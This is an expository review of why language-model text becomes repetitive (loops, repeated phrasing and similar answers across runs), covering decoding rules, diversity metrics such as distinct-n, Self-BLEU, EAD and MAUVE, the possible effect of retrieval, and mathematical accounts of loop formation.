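# Repetition and Lexical Diversity in Language-Model Text, and the Effect of Retrieval

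## How language models choose words, and three ways their text becomes repetitive

A language model is a program that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by estimating which token is likely to come next. This text can be repetitive in ways that human writing seldom is. The model may repeat a sentence endlessly, use the same phrase in every paragraph of an article, or write nearly the same story in response to a hundred separate requests. Many current systems also fetch outside documents while they write, a technique called retrieval. Developers adopted retrieval mainly to supply facts, but it might also affect repetition because the documents add wording and content from outside the model.

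*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* by Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) drew wide attention to the problem. It used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, with 762 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The researchers gave the model the openings of web pages and collected 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. When the software always took the most probable token, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a loop, compared with 0.28% of human texts.

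Those figures are out of date. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* that looping decreased as models grew and their training data improved, but then returned in reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

### From probabilities to a token

At each step the model takes the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps, where the bar means "given":

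P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Each new token joins the context for the next one, so an early pick affects everything after it.

A language model outputs a list of token probabilities, and a separate procedure, the decoding rule, uses them to choose a token. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the usual procedure to throwing a dart at a line divided into pieces, each as long as its token's probability. Most decoding rules change the lengths of the pieces before the throw. Greedy decoding skips the throw and chooses the token with the longest piece.

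Suppose the text so far is "The children walked down to the" and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that only four tokens can follow. The table gives each token's percentage chance under the different rules.

| Next token | Model's own probability | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| beach | 48 | 100 | 64 | 37 | 60 | 50 |
| river | 32 | 0 | 28 | 30 | 40 | 33 |
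| park | 16 | 0 | 7 | 22 | 0 | 17 |
| quarry | 4 | 0 | under 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding chooses "beach" every time. Because it considers only the next token, it can miss a more probable phrase. Suppose the most likely token after "beach" has a probability of 30%, while "bank" follows "river" with a probability of 70%. Then "river bank" has a joint probability of about 22%, compared with about 14% for the most likely two-token phrase starting with "beach".

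Beam search reduces this risk by keeping a fixed number of partial texts, extending each by one token, and retaining the most probable results. With two partial texts, it would find "river bank". It still searches for the most probable text and uses no randomness.

The other rules draw the next token at random. Sampling from the model's own probabilities gives "beach" a little under half the time, and over a longer stretch it rarely produces the same text as greedy decoding. If the top token had a 48% chance at each of ten steps, sampling would reproduce the greedy text about once in 1,500 attempts.

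The temperature, T, controls how often the draw picks less likely tokens. It works by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, this squares the probabilities before rescaling, and "beach" rises from 48% to 64%. At 2, it takes their square roots, and the probabilities of the four tokens move closer together. As the temperature approaches zero, the draw approaches greedy decoding.

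No temperature above zero removes a token altogether, and a real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of poor candidates, each improbable on its own. If together they hold 3% of the probability at every step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one of them, and everything after it will build on the mistake. Top-k sampling therefore discards all but the k most probable tokens before drawing one. Choosing k is difficult because the right value depends on the context. Even a small k that lets in wrong answers after "The capital of France is" can exclude good ones after "The story begins with".

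Holtzman and colleagues' solution is nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share p. In the table, p is 90%. "Beach" and "river" add up to only 80%, so the set also includes "park" but leaves out "quarry". The set is larger when the probability is spread over more tokens.

According to Aboulalaâ, nucleus sampling is the default in the chat systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually after a temperature adjustment, and developers of conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists greedy decoding as still widely used and cites Google's report on its Gemini models as an example.

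### Why open-ended writing suffers most

Holtzman and colleagues distinguish directed tasks, such as translation and summarisation, from open-ended generation, such as continuing an article or a story. In a directed task, the input determines most of what the output can contain. A program that has translated one clause still has the next clause of the source to translate, so searching for the most probable output works well. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend beam search for translation and summarisation but not for dialogue or stories.

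An open-ended task has many acceptable continuations, and the most probable one is often bland or repeats earlier text. Holtzman and colleagues compared model text with human text using perplexity, which can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model was in effect choosing among at each step. Human text scored 12.38. Greedy text scored 1.50 and beam search text 1.48, so nearly every token in them was highly predictable. Sampling from the unmodified probabilities scored 22.73, and nucleus sampling with p at 0.95 came closest to the human score at 13.13. The researchers conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, and that a model trained to predict one word at a time will have trouble capturing this.

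Models can fall into loops even when the task leaves them little freedom. Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *DharmaOCR*, found loops in the transcription of scanned pages, where the output must match the page almost word for word. Pipis and colleagues found them in competition mathematics, where each problem has one right answer. Sameness between answers, by contrast, is a fault only where answers ought to differ, which is not the case when the user asks for a sum.

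### Loops, within-text repetition and sameness across answers

A loop is output in which the same stretch of text recurs over and over until the length limit or an outside stop ends it. An invented example:

> The lighthouse stands on the northern cliff. The lighthouse stands on the northern cliff. The lighthouse stands on the northern cliff. The lighthouse stands on …

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example from a real model. Using greedy decoding, the model wrote a passable sentence about the age of a lunar crater, then one about its location, and then kept repeating the second sentence. In the Wikipedia articles used for comparison, 0.02% of sentences directly repeat the one before. Loops arise partly through self-reinforcement, in which each repetition raises the probability of the next.

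Within-text repetition is the reuse of words or phrases inside a single output, whether or not it becomes a loop. The text moves on and comes to a normal end, but it keeps returning to the same formula:

> The hotel offers a perfect blend of comfort and style. Its restaurant offers a perfect blend of tradition and flavour, and the garden offers a perfect blend of colour and calm.

Names and set phrases have to recur in a long article, as Xu and colleagues point out. The sensible target for repetition is therefore the level found in human writing.

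The third failure is low across-answer diversity, and a reader who sees only one answer cannot detect it. Suppose three people ask for the first line of a story about a sailor and receive these:

> Captain Elias Thorne had not seen land for forty days.
>
> Elias Thorne had not seen land in forty days.
>
> It was forty days since Captain Elias Thorne had last seen land.

A model can repeat itself across answers even when each answer reads well on its own. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave each model 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, using nucleus sampling at 0.9 and a temperature of 1. They converted the answers into vectors that represent meaning and compared them on a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Even with random sampling, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

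How alarming that is depends on the comparison. For reference, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will be somewhat similar. Among pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, they found that 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so an effect remains, but it is smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests.

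This concentration is well established. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. Of the twelve topics they tried, time drew some of the least varied answers, so the figure is not typical.

These failures can occur separately, although a loop is always a form of within-text repetition. The hotel description is repetitive without looping, and the three sailor openings resemble each other without repeating anything internally. Greedy decoding shows this most clearly, because it may produce a page with varied wording but will produce the identical page whenever it gets the same prompt. Conversely, two outputs can each loop on a different sentence and have almost nothing in common.

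In the GPT-2 measurements, only 0.78% of texts looped under top-k sampling at k = 40, close to the human rate of 0.28%. But separate texts shared more wording than human texts did, with a Self-BLEU score (a measure of shared phrases, where lower means more diverse) of 0.39 against 0.31. Nucleus sampling at 0.95 came near the human figures on both measures, with 0.36% of texts looping and a Self-BLEU score of 0.32. Reducing loops can therefore leave some of the similarity between texts in place, and a test that counts only loops would miss it.

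### Where retrieval enters

Retrieval means fetching passages from an external collection and using them while generating text. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, while a model that writes from its parameters alone is working closed-book. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence. Software converts the documents into vectors in advance and stores them in an index. When a query arrives, the software converts it in the same way, finds the closest documents and passes them to the model with the query. The survey presents RAG mainly as a fix for outdated knowledge and invented facts.

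Retrieved text can also enter elsewhere. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for AI-Generated Content*, sort the designs by where the retrieved material meets the model, which gives four entry points for text:

- The software can place whole passages in the prompt, where the model treats them like any other context.
- The network can attend to retrieved chunks through extra internal layers, as in the RETRO model that Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) built in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*.
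- The system can mix the model's next-token probabilities with a second set, drawn from the words that followed similar contexts in a text collection, as Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) did in *Generalization through Memorization*.
- The system can copy entire phrases out of a collection and string them together, which is the method of Lan, Cai and colleagues (2023) in *Copy Is All You Need*.

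Most people who use RAG today encounter the first design. *A Survey on RAG Meeting LLMs* (2024) explains that outsiders cannot access the internal layers or output probabilities of a closed commercial model, so they can add retrieved text only through the prompt. *ReFilter* (2026) adds that this design relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to use material in its prompt without further training.

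Retrieval could reduce repetition or increase it. Retrieved passages give the model new material to write about, which makes an open-ended task a little more like a directed one. But if the model receives the same passages on every run, its separate answers could become more similar in content.

All four designs still use a decoding rule for the final choice of each word, and changing only this rule cut GPT-2's looping rate from 73.66% to 0.36%. A fair comparison must therefore use the same rule with and without retrieval. With the rule fixed, does retrieval reduce loops, within-text repetition or sameness across answers, and by how much?

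## How repetition and diversity are measured

Studies that find retrieval reduces repetition usually rely on a single measure, which may capture only one of the three failures. Most measures count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, either within each text or across a set of texts.

| Measure | What it computes | What it picks up |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | Different n-grams as a share of all n-grams | Averaged over single texts: loops and within-text repetition. Pooled: all three failures, mixed together |
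| Rep-n, seq-rep-n | Duplicate n-grams as a share of all n-grams in one text | Loops and within-text repetition |
| Diversity score | Distinct-2 × distinct-3 × distinct-4 for one text | Loops and within-text repetition |
| Self-BLEU | Average n-gram overlap between each output and the others | Sameness across answers |
| Zipf coefficient | How steeply frequency falls from common words to rare ones | A narrow vocabulary in a set of outputs |
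| Compression ratio | Original file size divided by compressed size | All three failures, mixed together |
| MAUVE | Closeness of a set of outputs to a set of human texts | Any large departure from human writing, without identifying which |
| Loop rules | Whether a stretch of text recurs a set number of times | Loops |

### Counting n-grams in one text

The sentence "the cat sat on the mat and the cat sat on the mat" has 13 words but only six different ones, so its distinct-1 is 6/13. The general formula is:

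distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

The sentence contains 12 overlapping word pairs, of which seven differ: "the cat", "cat sat", "sat on", "on the", "the mat", "mat and" and "and the". Longer runs give these results:

| n | All n-grams | Different n-grams | Distinct-n | Rep-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 6 | 0.46 | 54 |
| 2 | 12 | 7 | 0.58 | 42 |
| 3 | 11 | 7 | 0.64 | 36 |
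| 4 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 30 |

Rep-n is the percentage of n-grams that are duplicates, 100 × (1 − distinct-n). *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2022) reports it alongside a summary measure called diversity, the product of distinct-2, distinct-3 and distinct-4. For the cat sentence, diversity is 7/12 × 7/11 × 7/10, or about 0.26. Rep-n comes from *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck and colleagues, 2019), which calls it seq-rep-n and scales it from 0 to 1.

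A score of 0.26 is very low for ordinary prose. Su and colleagues scored 128-token continuations of Wikipedia articles. Those written by humans scored 0.95, and 0.28% of their 4-grams were duplicates. Those generated by a small GPT-2 model with greedy decoding scored 0.04, with 62% duplicates.

These scores don't show where in a text the repetition occurs. A 200-token text that is varied for 150 tokens and then repeats one eight-token sentence to the end has a rep-4 of about 20. An article of the same length that reuses stock phrases throughout but never loops can have the same score. Distinguishing the two requires a rule that specifically detects loops.

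### Rules that flag loops

One such rule flags a text if it ends with a phrase repeated at least three times. Another flags it if any 30-gram occurs at least 20 times. The cat sentence triggers neither, since its repeated phrase occurs only twice and the sentence has only 13 words, too few for a 30-gram.

Loop rates from studies with different rules are not comparable because the rules' thresholds are far apart. If a model loops on a 12-token sentence, the same 30-gram recurs every 12 tokens and its twentieth occurrence ends at token 258. A 200-token continuation could therefore loop from its first word without triggering the 30-gram rule, while the end-of-text rule would flag it. However, the end-of-text rule would also flag a song that ends with a refrain repeated three times.

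Both rules also require exact matches. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) shows part of a numbered list in which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 52 nearly identical items. Most readers would call that a loop, but no 30-gram can recur in the printed items because each is shorter than 30 words and has its own number. Rep-n would still count the shared wording.

### Pooling outputs or averaging over them

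Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2 to measure how dull chatbots were. Four stock replies, including "I don't know", made up 32% of the output of one of their systems. "I don't know" gets a perfect distinct-1 when scored alone, because no word in it repeats. Li and colleagues therefore pooled the replies and, for distinct-1, divided the number of different words by the total number of words. A hundred copies of "I don't know" then score 3/300, or 0.01.

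The three invented story openings about Captain Elias Thorne show the same gap. No opening uses a word twice, so their average distinct-1 is 1. Together they contain 15 different words out of 31, so their pooled distinct-1 is 0.48.

A low pooled score may come from answers that resemble each other or from texts that each repeat a different sentence over and over. If a study reports "distinct-2" without stating which version it used, readers can't tell which failure it measured. The denominator also varies, though this matters less. Li and colleagues divided the number of different word pairs by the number of words, which gives the cat sentence a distinct-2 of 7/13. Later papers usually divide by the number of pairs, which gives 7/12.

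### Comparing each answer with the rest

Self-BLEU separates sameness across answers from repetition within them. It borrows BLEU, a score that researchers designed for machine translation. BLEU takes the shares of an output's 1-grams, 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams that also occur in a set of reference texts, multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root. It then lowers the result if the output is shorter than the closest reference. For Self-BLEU, the references are simply the model's other outputs:

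Self-BLEU = average over all outputs of BLEU(this output, all the others)

Here is the calculation for the three openings, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Opening | 1-grams shared | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | Length factor | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Captain Elias Thorne had not …" | 9/10 | 7/9 | 5/8 | 4/7 | 1 | 0.71 |
| "Elias Thorne had not …" | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
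| "It was forty days since …" | 8/12 | 5/11 | 2/10 | 1/9 | 1 | 0.29 |

The average is 0.53. Identical outputs would score 1, and outputs with no words in common would score 0, even if each one repeated itself. The third opening has the same content as the others in a different order, so its low score shows how much rewording alone can reduce the overlap. Comparing embeddings (vectors representing meaning) or the claims in each answer is a better way to measure whether outputs have the same content.

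Self-BLEU also depends on how many outputs a study collects. The first opening scores 0.58 against the second alone. Adding the third as a reference raises the score to 0.71, because "Captain Elias" now has a match. Extra references can only add matches, so a Self-BLEU from 50 answers is not comparable with one from 5,000.

### Measures of a whole collection

The Zipf coefficient is calculated from word frequencies alone. In most large collections of text, the frequency of the word at rank r is roughly proportional to 1/r^s, where s is the coefficient. Researchers estimate s from the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of frequency against the logarithm of rank. When s is 1, the tenth most common word occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. When s is 1.2, it occurs about a sixteenth as often, so a few common words make up more of the text.

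Shuffling every word in the collection would leave the coefficient unchanged, so it is a poor test for repeated phrases. It can even fall as repetition increases. In a page that repeats one sentence, nearly all the words are equally common, so the line is almost flat and the coefficient is low.

The compression ratio rises when phrases repeat. Programs such as gzip replace repeated text with a short pointer to the earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) reports ratios of 2.51 for human answers to 100 creative-writing prompts and 2.77 for answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The ratio is quick to compute and does not require choosing an n-gram length. However, gzip only finds repeats within the previous 32 kilobytes, or about 5,000 words, so the result for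 a large collection depends partly on the order of the texts.

Kambhatla and colleagues also use an "n-gram diversity score", which, unlike Su and colleagues' similarly named diversity score, is a sum. It adds distinct-1 through distinct-4, so its maximum is 4. The cat sentence scores 2.38.

MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, introduced, compares a set of model texts with a set of human ones. Software converts every text into a vector using a language model, sorts the vectors into clusters and works out what share of each set lies in each cluster. Call the human shares P and the model's shares Q. The usual way to compare two such sets of shares is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

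KL(P | Q) = sum over clusters of P × log(P / Q)

The KL divergence is zero when the shares match and infinite if some cluster holds human texts but no model texts. MAUVE avoids infinities by comparing P and Q each with a blend of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. Each λ between 0 and 1 gives a point with coordinates exp(−c × KL(Q | R)) and exp(−c × KL(P | R)), where c is a scaling constant. These points form a curve, and the MAUVE score is the area under it. The score reaches 1 only if P and Q are identical.

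Suppose there are two clusters, with the human texts split evenly between them and 90% of the model's texts in one. At λ = ½, the blend is split 70% to 30%, and the divergences are 0.12 for the model's texts and 0.09 for the human texts. With c = 1, the point is (0.89, 0.92). If the two sets were identical, it would be (1, 1).

The first coordinate falls when the model writes things people rarely write, such as loops, and the second falls when it omits things people do write, which is a loss of variety. The area alone does not show which of the two happened. In Su and colleagues' Wikipedia test, greedy text scored 0.03 and nucleus sampling 0.90, so the measure separates extreme cases. But its value depends on the model that supplies the vectors. Pillutla, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* that vectors from most language models gave useful results, while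 methods that didn't use such vectors failed to reproduce expected trends.

### Longer texts get lower scores

Distinct-1 tends to fall as a text gets longer, because every additional word increases the denominator but only new words increase the numerator, and new words become scarcer. Decades ago, researchers studying children's speech saw the same effect in their data, where children who talked more scored lower.

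The effect appears even when the source of the words never changes. Imagine drawing words at random from a vocabulary of V words, each equally likely. After C draws, the expected number of different words is:

V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C]

With V at 30,522, the vocabulary size of the language model BERT, 10,000 draws give a distinct-1 of 0.85 and 100,000 draws give 0.29.

Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, propose using this expected number as the denominator. Their expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) is:

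EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1) / V)^C])

N is the number of different words in the output, and C is the total number of words. Text made of randomly drawn words now scores about 1 at any length.

Schaffelder and Gatt fitted vocabulary curves to model answers, which can be used to check real text. For GPT-4o, n words of output contain about 21 × n^0.5565 different words. The table shows both scores calculated from that curve.

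| Words of output | Different words | Distinct-1 | EAD, V = 30,522 | EAD, V = 61,044 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,534 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 12,727 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.26 |

Distinct-1 drops by almost two thirds even though the writer is the same. With V at 30,522, the correction removes nearly all of this drop, but with V twice as large it does not. Liu and colleagues advise that the exact value of V matters little above about 30,000, which is reasonable for small samples. In large samples, the formula approaches N/V, so doubling V halves the score. Comparisons should use the same V and samples of similar size. Liu and colleagues also found that EAD still fell as length increased on Twitter data, possibly because the character limit makes people pack more into each message.

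EAD's correction can change how systems compare. Two of the chatbots that Liu and colleagues compared tied on distinct-1 at 2.35%, but one averaged 9.93 words per reply and the other 8.67. The system with longer replies scored higher on EAD, 5.23% to 4.80%, and human raters also judged it more diverse.

### Noise raises diversity scores

None of the n-gram measures depends on whether the text makes sense. A thousand words drawn at random from a vocabulary of 30,522 would almost certainly contain no repeated pair of adjacent words, so they would have a perfect distinct-2 score.

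Ma and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, report something similar from real models. They wanted artificial Reddit posts that researchers could share without exposing the people who wrote the originals. One method they tested adds random noise during training so that the model retains little about any single post. To judge the results, they trained a second, small model on the artificial posts and measured how often it predicted the next word correctly.

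| DistilGPT2 trained on Reddit posts | 2-gram diversity | Self-BLEU | Next-word accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without privacy noise | 0.64 | 0.19 | 17.9% |
| With privacy noise, three strengths | 0.94 | 0.01 | 4.8% to 5.9% |

By both diversity measures the noisy version is far better. Ma and Rajtmajer call its output "word salad".

Problems are harder to spot when the diversity score is less extreme. Su and colleagues used nucleus sampling to generate text from a model whose training penalised repetition. The text's diversity score was 0.95, the same as for human text, but human graders rated its coherence at 2.59, compared with 3.70 for the human text. So a diversity score at the human level doesn't establish that the writing is varied in the way human writing is, and a score well above that level is a reason to read the outputs.

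### When measures disagree

Two scores can rank the same systems differently because they measure different things. Schaffelder and Gatt scored four versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on how varied the wording was within each response and across responses, both on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Further training | Within responses | Across responses |
|---|---|---|
| On human answers | 76.55 | 52.08 |
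| On answers from several models | 75.49 | 52.99 |
| None | 75.12 | 55.11 |
| On answers from the same Llama model | 73.08 | 53.74 |

The version trained on human answers ranks first on the within-response scores and last on the across-response scores. The gaps are small, and on the within-response scores only the top and bottom versions differed significantly from the model with no further training. Even so, readers would get a different impression depending on which column a paper printed.

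Measures of the same failure can disagree too. Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, had six models write car-search queries under nine kinds of prompt. A prompt that described a British shopper's background raised distinct-2 by 0.007 over a plain prompt but did not improve Self-BLEU. A difference this small, found on only one of the two measures, is not good evidence that the background description made the queries more diverse.

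### Agreement with human judgement

Liu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the diversity of replies from ten chatbots, in groups of 15 replies. On everyday conversations, the correlation between the ratings and distinct-1 was 0.67, and EAD raised it to 0.70. On film dialogue the figures were 0.56 and 0.60. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.)

This is weaker support than it looks, because one chatbot came first by a wide margin on both measures and in the ratings for the everyday conversations. Without that chatbot, the correlations for those conversations, recalculated from the published scores, fall to 0.34 and 0.40. The raters were also told to allow for length rather than count different words, which favours a measure that corrects for length.

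Preferring a text is different from rating its diversity. Li and colleagues asked judges to choose the better of two chatbot replies, favouring replies specific to the conversation. The judges preferred Li and colleagues' system, which had a distinct-2 score of 0.27, to an older system based on machine translation, which scored 0.35.

The best evidence on measuring similarity between answers comes from *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), in which annotators rated how similar 90 pairs of answers were in meaning. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with BLEU between the two answers, the score Self-BLEU is built from, and 0.42 with embedding similarity. Ninety pairs are too few to conclude that BLEU is the better guide, and Qiu and colleagues had edited some of the pairs to vary their form. The result does suggest that word overlap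 reflects similarity in meaning better than one might expect, at least for answers to the same request, though word overlap still leaves most of the variation in people's ratings unexplained.

### What a sound comparison holds fixed

Retrieval can change the length of an answer, and length alone can change its score. The simplest safeguard is to cut all outputs to the same number of tokens before counting n-grams. Asking the model for shorter answers also changes how it writes, so it is not an equivalent safeguard. When Kambhatla and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to keep to roughly the length of the human answers, the compression ratio of its output fell from 2.77 to 2.57, most of the way to the human figure. A retrieval system that only shortened answers could lower its ratio as much. Loop rates need the full outputs, since a cut may remove the loop, and both systems need the same token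 limit.

Both systems should answer the same prompts the same number of times, because pooled distinct-n and Self-BLEU both worsen as outputs accumulate. The systems must also use the same decoding rule and the same penalty, if any, on words the model has already used, since one system may apply such a penalty by default.

The comparison also needs human answers to the same prompts, cut to the same length, as a target. Retrieved passages are often human writing, so a system that copies them will move towards the human figures on distinct-n and MAUVE even if the sentences it composes itself are as repetitive as before. Reporting the share of the output's n-grams copied from the retrieved passages would reveal this.

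Finally, some measure of quality has to accompany the diversity score. Ventirozos and colleagues used their artificial queries to train a small model that turns a shopper's request into search filters. Instructions about sentence structure increased the variety of the queries most, but improved that model's accuracy score by only 0.76 points on average. Personality cues left distinct-2 within 0.003 of the plain prompt's but improved accuracy by 1.73 points, so choosing between the two by distinct-2 would have meant picking the less useful one.

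## Mathematical explanations of why loops form

There are four main mathematical explanations of loops. One is a proof that greedy decoding must eventually repeat itself if nothing stops it. The other three address the harder question of why loops start so soon, and all rest on assumptions that real language models only partly meet.

### Finitely many contexts

Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the same context always leads to the same next token. A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, proves that if the software drops the oldest token whenever the window overflows, greedy text must end in a cycle. Only finitely many contexts fit in the window, so in a long enough text one of them must recur, and the model then repeats exactly what it wrote after that context the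 first time.

The proof allows the cycle to start extremely late. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 1,024, which gives about 10^4814 full contexts, and the model could go through nearly all of them before it starts to cycle. No context can recur before the window is full, because until then each context is one token longer than the last. The proof therefore does not explain the GPT-2 continuations that looped within 200 tokens, before their windows were full. Pakniyat calls looping "a direct consequence" of a deterministic system with finitely many states, but that is true only of the eventual cycle.

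The proof also requires that no outside text enters the context after the model starts writing. A system that retrieves passages once, before it starts writing, meets this condition because the passages are part of the starting context, but a system that keeps fetching documents as it writes does not.

Random sampling removes the guarantee. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats generation as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. If every token always has a nonzero probability, the text can always leave a cycle, though it may take a long time. The paper's toy model, with two tokens and a context window of three, settled into its long-run behaviour after about 300 steps at a temperature of 1, but had not settled after a million steps at 0.2.

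Decoding rules that discard tokens can discard the end-of-text token. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (2020) constructs a model that always stops when tokens are sampled from its full distribution but can run forever under such a rule.

### The most probable text is unusual

Beam search looks for highly probable text, and greedy decoding does so more crudely, but the most probable sequence can be repetitive and unlike typical ones. Suppose a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads in a row, which is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But more than 10^28 sequences have 60 heads and only one has 100, so real runs nearly always contain roughly 60 heads, and the repetitive sequence will almost certainly never occur.

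In information theory, the information content of a text is −log P(text), which is larger for less probable texts. Entropy is the average information content over everything the source could produce. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, 100 heads in a row is the most probable sequence of 100 tosses. Using base-2 logarithms, its information content is 74 bits, while the entropy of 100 tosses is 97 bits.

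Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, propose that text seems human when its information content is close to the entropy. They asked people to rate stories and summaries generated by models using several decoding rules. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy got higher ratings than the rest, and the worst-rated stories tended to carry far too little information. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) reports a similar pattern for individual words in human text, where each word's information content tends to be close to the average under the model's predictions at that point.

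Texts with abnormally high probability are also rare. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) proves that their share of all grammatical texts shrinks exponentially with length.

This explains why maximising probability gives unusual text, but not why the text repeats. The coin example produces a loop only because the odds are the same at every toss. Meister and colleagues note that in machine translation the most probable output is often an empty string, which is just as unusual but contains no repetition. They also acknowledge that the formal theory of typical sequences does not strictly cover language models, because it requires a source whose statistics stay the same over time.

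The most probable text can be bad even if the model has learned its training data perfectly. Yoshida and Goyal (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that a tiny amount of highly predictable junk in the data is enough to cause this. At the perplexity GPT-2 assigned to human text (12.38), an ordinary 200-token passage has a probability of about 10^−219. If one training text in a trillion were the same page of boilerplate, a perfect model would give that page a probability of 10^−12, far higher than that of any ordinary passage. When Yoshida and Goyal searched only among outputs of a fixed length, the most probable ones were more fluent and more relevant, but some were still degenerate, even with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

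### Words that too many others lead to

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) replaces the language model with one that predicts each word from only the previous one. This model is a matrix B whose entry B_ij is the probability that word j follows word i. The diagonal entry (B^k)_ii is the probability that a text starting at word i is at word i again after k steps.

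Fu and colleagues define the average repetition probability as:

R = sum over k ≥ 1 of trace(B^(2k)) / (ζn)^k

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, n is the vocabulary size and ζ is the share of B's entries that are above zero, so ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The exponent is 2k because going round a loop of k words twice takes 2k steps. Under greedy decoding only one word can follow each word, so ζn is 1 and R can become infinite.

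They then prove an upper bound, provided that ζn exceeds the spectral radius of B² (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues):

R ≤ ‖B²‖* / σ_min(ζnI − B²)

Here ‖B²‖* is the sum of the singular values of B², I is the identity matrix and σ_min is the smallest singular value. If ζnI − B² is also diagonally dominant, meaning that each diagonal entry outweighs the rest of its row and column, the denominator can be replaced by:

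minimum over words i of ½(ζn − outflow of i) + ½(ζn − inflow of i)

A word's outflow is the sum of its row in B², and its inflow is the sum of its column, which measures how strongly the words in the vocabulary lead to it. High inflow makes the denominator smaller and the bound larger. Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition comes from language itself, because some words are likely to follow too many others.

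The proof doesn't establish that conclusion, because a larger upper bound doesn't mean that R is larger. In an endless text with a vocabulary of four words, the bound and R are both 0.33 if all four words are always equally likely. If one word instead follows every word, including itself, 70% of the time and the other three follow 10% of the time each, the favoured word's inflow rises from 1 to 2.8 and the bound rises to 0.69, but R stays at 0.33. Repetition has increased, since the long-run chance that a word immediately repeats rises from 25% to 52%. R doesn't reflect this because it weights all four words equally, and the text has become less likely to return to the other three.

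To extend the result to real models, Fu and colleagues also assume that the table at each step is B plus random errors that average zero. But the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured is a systematic change, not random error.

Fu and colleagues also tested the idea by merging high-inflow pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this reduced the share of duplicate n-grams to 16–18%, compared with 19–22% for the sampling methods they had tuned. That fits their theory, though the improvement is modest.

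Vera Zúñiga (2026) reports a less favourable test in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. He gave each of 17 models 96 random two-token starts and let it continue greedily with only the last two tokens as context. In 12 of the 13 models suitable for the comparison, the most common final token was in the top tenth for inflow. But common words have high inflow simply because they are common. Compared with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, the final token stood out in only one of the 13 models.

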